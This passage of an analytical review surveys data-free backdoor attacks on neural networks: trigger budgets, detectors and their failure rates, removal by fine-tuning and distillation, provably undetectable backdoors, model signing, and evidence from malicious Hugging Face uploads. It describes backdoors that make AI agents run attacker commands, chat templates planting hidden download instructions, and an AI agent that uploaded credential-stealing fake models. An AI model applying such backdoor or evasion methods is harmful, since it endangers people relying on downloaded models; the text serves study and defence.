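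Most triggers in Odysseus cover 1% to 3% of an image and appear in random places. Larger triggers made attacks more effective when there was a single target class, but less effective when each true class had its own target. In the second case, the model has to recognise both the trigger and the object, and a larger trigger hides more of the object.

For speech, Liu and colleagues measured the trigger as a share of the recording's length. When the noise covered 5% of the recording, clean accuracy was 92.0% and the trigger worked on 82.8% of original recordings. At 15%, the figures were 97.5% and 100%. As with faces, success on outside recordings was misleadingly high, at least 99.8% throughout. They write that people can hardly hear the difference between the original and altered recordings, and offer sample recordings and plots of the sound as evidence. A listening test with many people would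 be stronger evidence than the plots.

A word can't be made fainter the way a pixel pattern can, but a text trigger can be measured by the share of the input it takes up. Liu and colleagues' trigger for the sentence model was a sequence of five words in an input of 64, or 7.8%. The single string "cf" that Yang and colleagues used takes up 10% of a ten-word review and 0.3% of a 300-word one, but a reader may notice it in either. Lou and colleagues' method rewrites the whole sentence to fit a pattern. This is a very large distortion if measured by the number of changed words, although the result may read more naturally than a sentence with "cf" in it. A useful budget for text would need to account for grammar and meaning as well as the number of changes.

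### Does scarcer data require a larger trigger?

A visible trigger is safer for an attacker without the original data, who cannot easily repair damage to the main task. The more strongly the trigger activates a neuron, the less the attacker has to change the model's weights. In the earlier example, a trigger that gave one neuron an activation of 100 let the attacker raise a single weight by only 0.1. If a tight distortion budget limits the activation to 20, the weight has to rise by 0.5, and the side effect on clean faces is five times as large. An attacker with the original photographs could train the model to compensate.

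The published results fit this argument only in part. Cao and colleagues had no data, and their trigger of 2 × 2 pixels, about 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, worked every time. However, it had to match the required pixel values almost exactly, so it could not be faint. Choudhary and colleagues, who had clean samples from the training distribution, spread their trigger over the whole image and allowed changes of up to 24/255. *DSA* set a much stricter limit of 4/255, and its attacker had the training set. These attacks differ in so many other ways that the apparent link between more data and fainter triggers could be a coincidence.

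The test closest to a direct comparison is in *DSA*, where Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of CIFAR-10 network on data poisoned by different attacks. They varied the number of poisoned images and left each attack's own settings unchanged.

| Trigger | 2,500 poisoned images | 500 poisoned images | 250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNets) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended overlay | 100% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
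| Pattern hidden separately in each image (SSBA) | 98.1% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| Rounding and dithering (*BppAttack*) | 98.3% | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| Computed for each image (*DSA*) | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

The visible patch needed few examples, while the rounding and dithering trigger almost stopped working. Part of that drop may come from the setting, since *BppAttack* was designed for an attacker who also controls training. The last row is an exception, because a faint trigger can work with few poisoned images if the attacker computes it carefully. But computing it took a clean classifier and a large set of pictures. Data and visibility may therefore be partial substitutes, so that an attacker with less data needs a more visible trigger.

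However, this test limits how many images the attacker alters, not how many the attacker can see. Liu and colleagues varied the size and transparency of the trigger, but always used the same computed training data. Lv and colleagues compared related and unrelated substitute pictures, but did not look for the faintest trigger that works with each. A controlled test would keep the model and attack method fixed while giving the attacker the original data, then a small sample, then unrelated pictures, then no data. At each step, it would measure the smallest ε that reaches a fixed success rate on original inputs with a fixed loss of clean accuracy, after subtracting the same trigger's success rate on the unmodified model.

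## Detecting and removing backdoors without the training data

A small trigger is hard for people to notice, but it can make a backdoor easier for software to find. It should take a large change to a picture to make a clean face-recognition model identify any politician as one chosen politician, but if the model has a backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses, adding the glasses is enough. The best-known detector searches for this difference in the size of the change needed.

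The defender usually has little data. The photo agency has the model file it downloaded and perhaps a few labelled press photographs. A website that hosts other people's models may have thousands of model files and no test images for any of them.

### Searching for the smallest change

Neural Cleanse (2019) needs some clean images. For each class k, the defender searches for a patch that makes the model answer k for every image while covering as little of the image as possible. The quantity to minimise is

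(images that the model does not assign to k) + λ × (size of the patch)

Gradient descent adjusts only the patch, not the model's weights. The defender then compares the patches for all the classes. Suppose the ten patches for the agency's model cover 12, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115 pixels. The median is 97.5, and half of the patches are within 10 pixels of it. The smallest is 85.5 pixels below the median, more than eight times that distance, so the defender flags the model and names the smallest patch's class as the likely target. If the smallest patch covered 70 pixels, it would be only 27.5 below the median, a gap that could occur by chance in a model without a backdoor.

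The method therefore works only if a small change sets off the backdoor. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on several kinds of trigger. The table shows the share of backdoored models the method caught, with false alarms on at most 5% of clean models.

| Trigger | Traffic signs | ImageNet subset | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 75% | 90% | 83% |
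| Faint overlay on the whole image | 100% | 68% | 70% | 90% |
| Filter that changes the colours | 51% | 23% | 13% | 32% |
| Patch that works on some classes only | 21% | 0% | 7% | 23% |

Neural Cleanse usually detected the overlay, even though it covers the whole image. A model trained on an overlay may also respond to a small piece of it, and the search can then find a patch much smaller than the attacker's trigger. A small patch imitates a colour filter poorly, which may explain the lower rates in the third row. In the last row, the search fails because it looks for one change that works on every image, while the backdoor affects only some classes.

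False alarms can also be a problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020), ran Neural Cleanse on 85 backdoored and 85 clean models. It caught 48 of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 31 of the clean ones. Their own detector for defenders with only a few images, given two to five per class, caught 82 and wrongly flagged one. For each class, it computes one change that works on many images and separate changes for single images. If the class is a backdoor's target, both kinds of change tend to exploit the backdoor, so they produce similar features inside the network.

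Neural Cleanse is also slow, because it repeats the search for every class. In Fu and colleagues' tests, it took about ten hours to check one traffic-sign model with 43 classes.

### Starting from noise

Wang and colleagues also built DF-TND, a detector that needs no real images. It starts from random noise and searches for a small change that strongly activates the neurons just before the network's final layers. Liu and colleagues computed their trigger in much the same way, but they knew which neuron they wanted to activate, whereas DF-TND has to identify the relevant neurons during the search. DF-TND then measures how much the change raises each class's logit, averaged over many noise images. If one logit rises by 30 and none of the others by more than 3, the defender flags the model.

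Wang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for DF-TND on ten backdoored and ten clean models. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Ten models of each kind make 100 pairs, so 0.99 means that about one pair was in the wrong order. The AUC does not depend on the defender's threshold, so it does not give a false-alarm rate. It fell to 0.70 for backdoors that worked only 30% of the time.

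DF-TND did much worse in a larger test by Fu and colleagues, where it caught 11% of backdoored models and falsely flagged 5% of clean ones. It caught 76% of the ImageNet models with a patch trigger but none of the comparable CIFAR-10 models. Fu and colleagues suggest that it works better on deeper networks because it can reconstruct clearer images from them.

FreeEagle detects backdoors without reconstructing images. It cuts the network at a middle layer and, for each class, uses gradient descent to find a set of values at that layer that the rest of the network classifies as that class with high confidence. It then records the small probabilities that the network gives to the other classes. In a backdoored model, the target class tends to receive an unusually large share of these probabilities, because training has biased the later layers towards it.

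FreeEagle averages the leftover probabilities that each class receives and compares the highest average with the rest:

(highest average − upper quartile) / (upper quartile − lower quartile)

Suppose the lower and upper quartiles are 0.001 and 0.002, and one class has an average of 0.012. The score is (0.012 − 0.002) / 0.001 = 10, whereas clean models for colour images usually score about 1. An unusually low score is also suspicious. Models already assign high leftover probabilities between naturally similar classes, such as cats and dogs. A weak backdoor can add another high average that doesn't exceed the averages for those classes, which widens the gap between the quartiles and lowers the score.

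FreeEagle caught between 70% and 100% of models with patch, overlay or filter triggers, including those whose backdoors affected only some classes. Fu and colleagues got these results by setting the threshold separately for each combination of dataset, network and attack, but a real defender would not know the attack. Across all the models together, FreeEagle caught 65% and raised false alarms on 4% of clean models, while Neural Cleanse caught 28% and raised false alarms on 5%. FreeEagle works less well when there are few classes, because an outlier is then harder to recognise.

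### Feeding random numbers into the last layers

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* presents HTell, which tests a model without running a search by feeding random numbers directly into its head (the last layer or last few layers). A clean head with ten classes might give each class an average probability of roughly 0.1, while a backdoored head might give the target class 0.45, because planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the range of internal features that the head assigns to the target. HTell flags the model if the highest average is above a threshold.

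HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. The table compares it with older detectors on a smaller set. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | DF-TND | FreeEagle | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% / 0% | 40% / 50% | 35% / 10% | 100% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53% / 18% | 20% / 5% | 26% / 17% | 98% / 4% |
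| Traffic signs | 54% / 13% | 7% / 9% | 44% / 12% | 99% / 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 61% / 16% | 1% / 2% | 16% / 7% | 99% / 0% |

FreeEagle's rates here are far below those Fu and colleagues reported. In their test, DF-TND's rates were likewise far below what its 0.99 score would suggest. Each detector did best in the paper that introduced it, so HTell's results may also fall when other researchers choose the models.

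HTell needs no data for the model under test, but choosing its settings for each architecture requires training many similar models first. The researchers trained 570, of which 85 were clean and 485 were backdoored. When they imitated attackers who knew how HTell works, the detection rate fell to between 5% and 54%. Probing an earlier part of the network raised it to between 69% and 92%.

HTell caught all 64 models that the researchers altered with Cao and colleagues' attack, which edits a few weights without any data, and flagged none of 64 clean ones. Cao and colleagues proved that some defences cannot find their backdoor, but the proof does not cover HTell, because HTell feeds random numbers into the head and so skips the switch at the start of the backdoor's path. The numbers probably reach the path's last neuron directly, and that neuron strongly favours the target class.

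Even a false-alarm rate of 2% is a problem for a large website that hosts models. Suppose it has 100,000 models, of which 100 contain backdoors. HTell would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 2,100 clean models, so only about one in 22 flagged models would have a backdoor. The website would need a slower second check, or would have to ask many honest developers to explain themselves.

These detectors were designed mainly for image classifiers. In a text model, the defender has to replace whole words instead of changing pixels gradually. One option is to try every word. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so inserting each one into ten test sentences takes 300,000 runs, which is feasible. Testing every pair of words in the same way would take about 9 billion runs. Neither search would find Lou and colleagues' trigger, which is a sentence structure with no fixed words. If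 the model writes text instead of choosing from a list of classes, the defender also has to guess what the attacker wants it to write.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also treat every downloaded model as suspect and try to remove any backdoor it might contain. Fine-tuning on clean data may gradually overwrite the backdoor. Pruning deletes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. Fine-pruning does both. Distillation trains a student model to copy the answers of a teacher model.

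*DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods on CIFAR-10 models with nine backdoors, made by three attacks with triggers of three sizes. The existing methods used 2,000 clean images, while the paper's own method, also called DHBE, used none.

| Method | Mean clean accuracy | Mean attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 94.95% | 87.31% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.57% | 14.31% | 96.41% |
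| Fine-pruning | 91.85% | 30.63% | 69.07% |
| Distillation (NAD) | 90.62% | 3.60% | 9.98% |
| DHBE | 94.27% | 1.59% | 4.48% |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of mistakes on clean images and left one backdoor almost intact. More aggressive fine-tuning removes more of the backdoor but also makes the model worse at its main task. The defender does not know the trigger, so they cannot measure whether the backdoor is gone and have to guess when to stop. With only 500 clean images, removing the backdoor with the older methods lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

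DHBE combines distillation with a search for triggers. The student starts as a copy of the suspect model. One network generates inputs on which the student and the suspect model disagree, and training teaches the student to match the suspect model's logits on them. Another network generates small patches that change the student's answers as much as possible, and training teaches the student to ignore them. The student's loss is

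(difference between the two models' logits) + 0.1 × (change in the student's logits when a patch is added)

If the two models' logits differ by 0.5 on a generated input and a patch changes the student's logits by 20, the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, so training mainly reduces the response to the patch. Lv and colleagues also matched logits, but to plant a backdoor.

The process took about six hours on one graphics card. It assumes that the trigger changes the input only a little. Yan and colleagues measure the size of the change by adding up the changes to all the brightness values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A 5 × 5 colour patch can change an image by at most 75, while they estimate the distance between typical cat and dog images in CIFAR-10 at about 283. They note that the classes are closer together in face recognition. A method that teaches the model to ignore small changes could therefore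 make it worse at telling people apart.

### Backdoors that survive distillation

A more drastic option is to train a student from scratch on clean images. The student never sees the trigger, so it has little opportunity to learn the backdoor. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for four older attacks on ImageNet. The triggers worked on more than 96% of images in the original models but on less than 1% in the students.

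They then built an attack that survives distillation. As the trigger, the attacker chooses a pattern that already occurs in many ordinary images, such as similar colours in one corner, and labels the images that contain it as the target class. When a student later copies the model's answers on clean images, some of those images contain the pattern, so the student learns the backdoor too. The trigger worked on 94.8% to 99.0% of images in the students.

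When Lee and colleagues distilled the model on 50 ImageNet classes that included the target class, the trigger worked on the distilled model at least 94.7% of the time, but it never worked when they left the target class out. Fine-tuning left one version of the backdoor working on 99.8% of images in a large network, but on only 3.0% in a smaller one. A pruning method that needs no data completely removed a different version from both networks.

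This attacker controls the labels of the original training data, so the result does not show that a data-free attack can survive distillation. Cao and colleagues' backdoor probably would not survive it, because clean images almost never activate the backdoor and so give the student model almost nothing to copy.

But distillation is hard for a defender who lacks data. When Lee and colleagues used computer-generated pictures instead of photographs, the student model's clean accuracy was only about 15%.

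### Proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the backdoored versions of some networks from clean ones, even with access to all the weights. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Their proof for a defender who can read the weights covers only networks with a single layer of random weights, where the randomness can conceal a backdoor. Practical networks have many layers, and their trained weights follow no known distribution.

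Choudhary and colleagues extend the result to the fully connected layers at the end of a pre-trained image classifier, where each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. They define detection as a game in which a referee flips a coin to decide whether to give the defender a backdoored model or a clean reference model, and the defender has to say which it is. If P is the probability of a correct answer, the defender's advantage is |2P − 1|. Random guessing gives P = 0.5 and an advantage of 0, while a defender who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12.

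The reference model is the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise with a faint pattern hidden in it. Every efficient defender's advantage in telling the two models apart provably shrinks towards 0 as the layers get wider.

Finding that pattern means solving a statistical problem called sparse PCA. Given many lists of random numbers, the task is to decide whether they are pure noise or vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few positions in each list. In a list of 512 numbers, there are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 positions, which is too many to check. The proof assumes that no efficient method exists when the extra variation is small enough. This assumption is unproven, and its main support is a widely believed conjecture about how hard it is to find a hidden group of mutually connected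 points in a random network.

The proof also assumes that the original classifier scores its top class clearly above the others on almost all inputs, and that the noise is too weak to change which class scores highest. The proof does not specify how small the advantage must be for a layer of a given width, so it does not guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable in a network of ordinary size.

### What the detector tests show

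Choudhary and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on nine combinations of dataset and network, with ten backdoored models and ten clean, noise-added copies for each. The mean advantage was 0.12. They calculated advantage here as the absolute difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so a detector that flags more clean copies than backdoored models also appears to have an advantage.

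| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Noise-added copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were useless in these tests. UNICORN flagged nearly twice as many backdoored models as clean copies, a gap that chance would rarely produce, but it missed more than two thirds of the backdoors. The tests did not include HTell.

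A simple accuracy test might do better on some of these models. In one network that reads house numbers, the backdoor reduced clean accuracy from 94.3% to 85.2%, a loss of 9.1 points, although the paper's abstract gives 8 as the upper limit. The noise alone reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points on any network. On 200 labelled images, the noise-added copy would make about 11 mistakes and the average backdoored version about 30. The proof allows the defender to use such images, so at this size the two models are not really indistinguishable. The vision transformers lost between 0.2 and 1.4 points, a drop that would be much harder to notice. In practice, a user also has to know how accurate the unaltered model should be.

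### Is a noise-added copy a fair comparison?

The more basic objection is that people don't normally publish classifiers with random noise added to their last layers. The operators of a model-hosting website want to distinguish backdoored models from the clean ones that people upload, and the proof does not cover that comparison.

Choudhary and colleagues reply that a model counts as clean if it behaves like a clean model. The noise-added copy gives nearly the same answers as the original and has no planted trigger, so flagging it is a false alarm. Under this definition, no efficient detector can reliably catch their backdoored models without also flagging many clean ones.

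The reply is convincing as an argument about perfect detectors, but weaker as practical advice. A website could reject every model with unexplained noise in its last layers. It would wrongly reject noise-added copies, but this would do little harm if honest developers rarely upload them. The proof does not rule out this kind of detector, though it is unclear whether software could detect the noise without access to the original weights.

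Choudhary and colleagues also argue that any advantage a detector has against the noise-added copy carries over to the original, because the two models make almost the same predictions. This is reasonable for a detector that uses only the models' predictions, but one that reads the weights could give very different results for the two models. The predictions also differed on some test images, with agreement ranging from 97.17% to 99.97%.

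### Fine-tuning the undetectable backdoor

The proof concerns detection, so it leaves open whether a defender can remove the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of their backdoored models on 390 to 730 clean images. The table shows the attack success rate before fine-tuning and after 20 passes through these images.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
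| Small convolutional network | 99.5% → above 99% | 75.5% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% → 40.3% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 60.8% → 21.9% |
| Vision transformer | 99.6% → above 99% | 95.5% → 63.6% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

Clean accuracy recovered much faster than the backdoor faded. In the small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after a single pass, close to the original 80.2%, while the trigger still worked almost every time. A user who fine-tunes a model and sees its accuracy improve could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

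DHBE might not help either, because this trigger covers the whole image. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the permitted 24/255 gives a total change of 289, slightly more than Yan and colleagues' estimate of the distance between cats and dogs. Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on methods that neutralise backdoors without detecting them, and cite theoretical research on this by Goldwasser and colleagues (2025).

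### Checks that need no detection

A defender who has the original weights can avoid most of these difficulties by comparing them with the suspect model's weights. The comparison will show that someone changed the model, but not whether the change is harmless noise or a backdoor.

The original developer can make this check easy by signing the model. Software reduces the file to a short fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. The developer signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and users check the signature with a matching public key. If the photo agency's file fails the check, the agency can reject it without working out what changed. Signing protects against anyone who downloads a model, alters it and passes it off as the original, including the attackers described by Liu and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues. It works even if the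 backdoor is undetectable.

A valid signature shows who released the file, but not whether the model is safe. A developer can sign a backdoored model deliberately, or without knowing that its training data was poisoned. Checking the file also does not protect against Rakin and colleagues' attack, which flips bits after the model has been loaded into memory. To detect that attack, the owner would have to regularly recompute the fingerprint of the running weights.

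Many people also publish fine-tuned or compressed versions of other developers' models. These differ from the original even when no one has added a backdoor, so whoever makes the changes has to sign the new version, and the user has to trust that person too. Users can sometimes still compare part of the model. For example, if a publisher says they retrained only the last layer, all the earlier layers should match the original exactly.

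When no trusted original exists, the agency can run two models from unrelated sources and have a person review any picture on which they disagree. If each model is 95% accurate, they will disagree on at most 10% of clean pictures. A trigger planted in one model will usually leave the other's answer unchanged, so most triggered pictures will go to the reviewer. The check is weaker if the trigger also fools unaltered models, or if both developers trained on the same poisoned pictures.

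## Does doing without the training data make attacks easier?

Checking every downloaded model takes effort, so it matters how likely an attack is. Researchers often present attacks that don't need the training data as a more realistic threat than older ones. Lv and colleagues call access to the data unrealistic in many situations, such as when it is private. Cao and colleagues write that needing no data makes their attack significantly more practical.

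The argument that attacks are easier when they don't need the training data depends on five claims. The first two are that developers release many models without the training data, and that an attacker can still plant a working backdoor in such a model with little effort. These have good support. The other three are that the attacker can get someone to use the altered model, that the attacker can later present the trigger to it, and that no easier attack would achieve the same goal. The evidence for these is much weaker.

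### Models released without their data

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases of general-purpose language models. They class 27 as open-weight, which means the developer publishes the weights but little of what went into making them. Developers gave the size of the training data for 23 of these 27. Only one of the 27 met the standard for naming public datasets, and none documented the data well enough for someone else to reproduce it. All 14 of the more open releases documented it that well. The two groups differ partly by definition, because access to the data helped determine which group a release belonged to. The releases are also a selected sample, so 27 out of 41 is not an estimate for all models.

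*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Models with available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

The first claim therefore holds, and applies to a growing share of the models people use. The claim may matter less for language models than these figures suggest, because an attacker rarely needs the original text. Yang and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors in BERT using Wikipedia passages. Lacking the original data is a greater obstacle when attacking a classifier trained on private photographs or patient records, a kind of model Islam and Zaman did not study.

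### What an attack costs

The table lists reported times for planting one backdoor without the original training data. Lv and colleagues also ran two older attacks on their own server, so the times for those two are easier to compare with the time for their own attack.

| Attack | Main task of the model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Trojaning Attack | Recognising 2,622 faces | Laptop without a graphics card | 87 hours |
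| Liu and colleagues, Trojaning Attack | Judging the attitude of sentences | Laptop without a graphics card | 1.7 hours |
| TrojanNet, run by Lv and colleagues | ImageNet objects | One RTX 3090 graphics card | 6.2 hours |
| *DBIA*, run by Lv and colleagues | ImageNet objects | One RTX 3090 graphics card | 30 minutes |
| Lv and colleagues | Film reviews | One RTX 3090 graphics card | 2.1 hours |
| Lv and colleagues | ImageNet objects, vision transformer | One RTX 3090 graphics card | 1.2 hours |
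| Lv and colleagues | Recognising faces | One RTX 3090 graphics card | 46 minutes |
| Lv and colleagues | Income from census records | One RTX 3090 graphics card | 70 seconds |
| Cao and colleagues | ImageNet objects, ResNet-101 | One graphics card | 0.07 seconds |

An RTX 3090 is a gaming graphics card. If one rents for 50 cents an hour, the slowest of Lv and colleagues' own attacks costs about a dollar. The attack times are a rough guide, since the one for *DBIA* is about 11 times as long as the *DBIA* paper reports. They also exclude failed attempts and time spent learning the method.

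These attacks are quick mainly because the attacker starts with a trained model. Liu and colleagues report that their attack usually takes minutes or hours, compared with weeks or months for ordinary training. An attacker who had the original data could fine-tune the same model just as quickly, and the model would probably lose less accuracy on clean inputs. Doing without the data therefore doesn't make an attack quicker, but it does make a quick attack possible on models whose training data are private.

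Attacking much larger models also appears to take little effort. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) attacked AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use other software on someone's behalf. Their attack, Lazarus, makes the model write a command the attacker has chosen when a trigger appears. In a model with about 8 billion weights, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The altered model produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of those without it.

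They fitted this edit using only 23 recorded sessions, collected by running the unaltered model. A language model can generate much of its own substitute data, so an attacker doesn't need the slow inversion that Liu and colleagues used for faces. However, on a model with 27 billion weights, the attack worked only 51% of the time with 23 sessions, compared with 83.7% with 2,393.

The attacker may not need much expertise either. According to Zeng and colleagues, the coding agent Claude Code discovered the central idea of their attack on its own in February 2026. The researchers then spent several months developing and testing the idea, so their example does not show that a beginner with an agent could have produced the finished attack.

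### Getting someone to use the altered model

An attacker who needs 0.07 seconds to alter a model could alter a thousand in little over a minute, but would still have to get someone to install one. Researchers usually imagine the attacker republishing a popular model. In Liu and colleagues' work on pre-trained vision models, for example, the attacker puts the altered copy on a website that resembles the original site.

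Many people already use copies that someone other than the original developer has modified. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The next most popular account, that of the developer DeepSeek, had 9.6%. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safety restrictions removed. Anyone who wants such a model has to accept weights that someone has changed.

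Attackers do upload malicious models, but almost all the documented attacks use a file containing a program that runs on the victim's computer, rather than a model with a backdoor in its weights. News reports often group these two very different things together.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) loaded and ran 145,000 models from three repositories and recorded what each did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those they tested from that site. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was presented as a language model that should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but its file was 10 kilobytes. It connected the victim's computer to the attacker's and was downloaded 108 times in three days.

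All 41 models ran harmful code, the only kind of attack this test can detect. A backdoored face-recognition model would pass because it makes no suspicious connections and opens no private files.

The count also depends heavily on the scanner. Ali and Case ran older scanners, which look for suspicious commands inside the files, on a sample of 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565 models, about seventy times the 8 that turned out to be malicious.

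A larger scan, reported by Düzgün (2026) in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, covered all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The title's claim about the number of victims is too strong, because one person can download a model several times and may never run it. Two of the files had a program for controlling a Windows computer hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software doesn't read when it loads the model.

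All five files, including the same two, had altered chat templates, which are short scripts that arrange a conversation into the text the model reads. In the other three, a trigger phrase from the user made the template add a hidden instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. To the user, this would look much like a backdoor in the model, but it requires no change to the weights. Hugging Face had disabled all five files by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one was still available from Ollama, another distributor.

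Some attackers don't even supply a working model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that uploaded fake models containing code to steal passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog, the security company that discovered them, found no real victims. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026) reports a wave of fake copies of the language model Qwen2 that secretly mined cryptocurrency, and one of the most popular copies contained no neural network.

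People have also uploaded models with altered weights. The clearest example was a demonstration in 2023, when the company Mithril Security edited the language model GPT-J-6B to state a chosen falsehood and put it on Hugging Face, a public model repository. Zeng and colleagues cite this case and note that the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

None of these reports documents anyone using a model with backdoored weights against real victims. They are poor evidence that it has never happened, because the scans looked for harmful code and altered templates rather than backdoored weights. A victim might also mistake an attack for an ordinary error, such as the photo agency's model misnaming one politician in one photograph.

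### Presenting the trigger

Even after someone installs the altered model, the attacker usually has to find out where it is running. A person who publishes a face-recognition model may see 2,000 downloads without learning which ones led to a door camera. Publishing widely therefore increases the number of possible victims but makes it harder to reach any particular one. An insider who supplies the model for a known building doesn't have this problem.

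The difficulty of an attack also depends on who controls the input. A freelance photographer can easily send the photo agency a picture containing a trigger. To use a backdoor in a hospital's model for reading brain scans, an attacker would need to alter a scan before the model receives it. Someone with that much access to the hospital's systems might be able to change the diagnosis directly.

AI agents make the trigger easier to deliver, because the victim can supply it without knowing. Zeng and colleagues used ordinary text as triggers, and suggest that an attacker could target a particular victim by using the name of a server or software project. The trigger can be in the user's request or in something the agent reads while it works. The agent can then run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website, so the attacker also learns that the backdoor has worked.

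A more common trigger phrase will set off the backdoor more often on computers that don't interest the attacker, so someone may notice it sooner. The attacker also has to guess which software the victim uses to run the agent, because each program uses its own command format. When Zeng and colleagues tested an edited model with a format they had not used for fitting, it produced exactly the right command only 40% of the time.

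### Easier ways to reach the same goal

An attacker who wants to control the victim's computer can hide a program in the model file. The program can run as soon as the victim loads the model, and the attacker needs neither a trigger nor knowledge of neural networks. The attackers in the repository reports either did this or altered a template, which suggests that they found these methods easier or more useful than a backdoor in the weights.

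However, defenders can block this route more easily. Some file formats, such as SafeTensors, store only the weights and cannot run code when the user opens them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that this format does not prevent malicious behaviour by the model itself. As more users adopt safe formats and better scanners, backdoors in the weights may become more attractive to attackers.

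Attackers could also alter a language model's chat template, which requires no changes to the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports uploading several models with altered templates to Hugging Face, and shows that a completed security scan of one raised no warning. Templates are readable text, though, so a suspicious user can inspect them, and most image classifiers don't have them.

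Adversarial examples work without the attacker having to get a backdoored model installed. If a door camera uses a public face-recognition model, an intruder can download the same model and use it to design eyeglass frames that fool the camera. For one person entering one building, this may well be easier than a backdoor attack.

A backdoor is more useful than an adversarial pattern when several people need to share a small trigger. An adversarial pattern as small as Cao and colleagues' patch of 2 × 2 pixels would not work. The attacker can also plant the backdoor before deciding which inputs to use it on.

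For AI agents, the main alternative is prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker does not need to change the model and can target agents whose weights are secret. Zeng and colleagues argue that a backdoor is harder to filter out, because the text that triggers it can be harmless. Someone checking the input would find a server name, for example, but no instruction to steal a password.

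For many goals, there are therefore easier attacks than putting a backdoor in the weights. A backdoor in the weights has the clearest advantage when the victim accepts only safe file formats and the attacker wants a simple trigger that works on many inputs. These conditions hold for some important systems, but there is no good estimate of how many.

### Who already has the necessary access?

One could object that the training data were never the main obstacle, because even an attacker who needs no data still has to change weights that someone else will use. On this view, doing without the data only moves the difficulty to distributing the model and getting permission to change its file.

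Many people already have the access these attacks require. People who publish modified copies of popular models have the weights and an audience, but usually not the training data. The same may be true of an employee at a company that hosts models, such as the model marketplace insider in Lv and colleagues' example. These people gain the most from an attack that doesn't need that data.

The reply is weaker for other groups. Zeng and colleagues warn about employees of AI developers who can change a model before its release. Some of them can also read the training data and could already use older methods. A company that fine-tunes models for customers normally receives the customers' examples along with permission to change the weights, much like the dishonest trainer in BadNets. It needs a data-free attack only to protect abilities that those examples do not cover.

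The objection is therefore correct that distribution and write access are now the main obstacles for an outsider. But people who republish or host models can now plant backdoors that they could not have planted before, so it would be wrong to conclude that nothing has changed.

### More possible attackers or more attacks?

An attack that needs no training data lets more people plant a backdoor, but it doesn't necessarily lead to more backdoor attacks. Suppose 1,000 people could get an altered face-recognition model installed somewhere, and 50 of them have its training data. The attack raises the number who could plant a backdoor from 50 to 1,000. But if the only attackers among them are ten criminals who want to break into the victim's computer, and all ten find it simpler to hide a program in the model file, there will still be no backdoor attacks.

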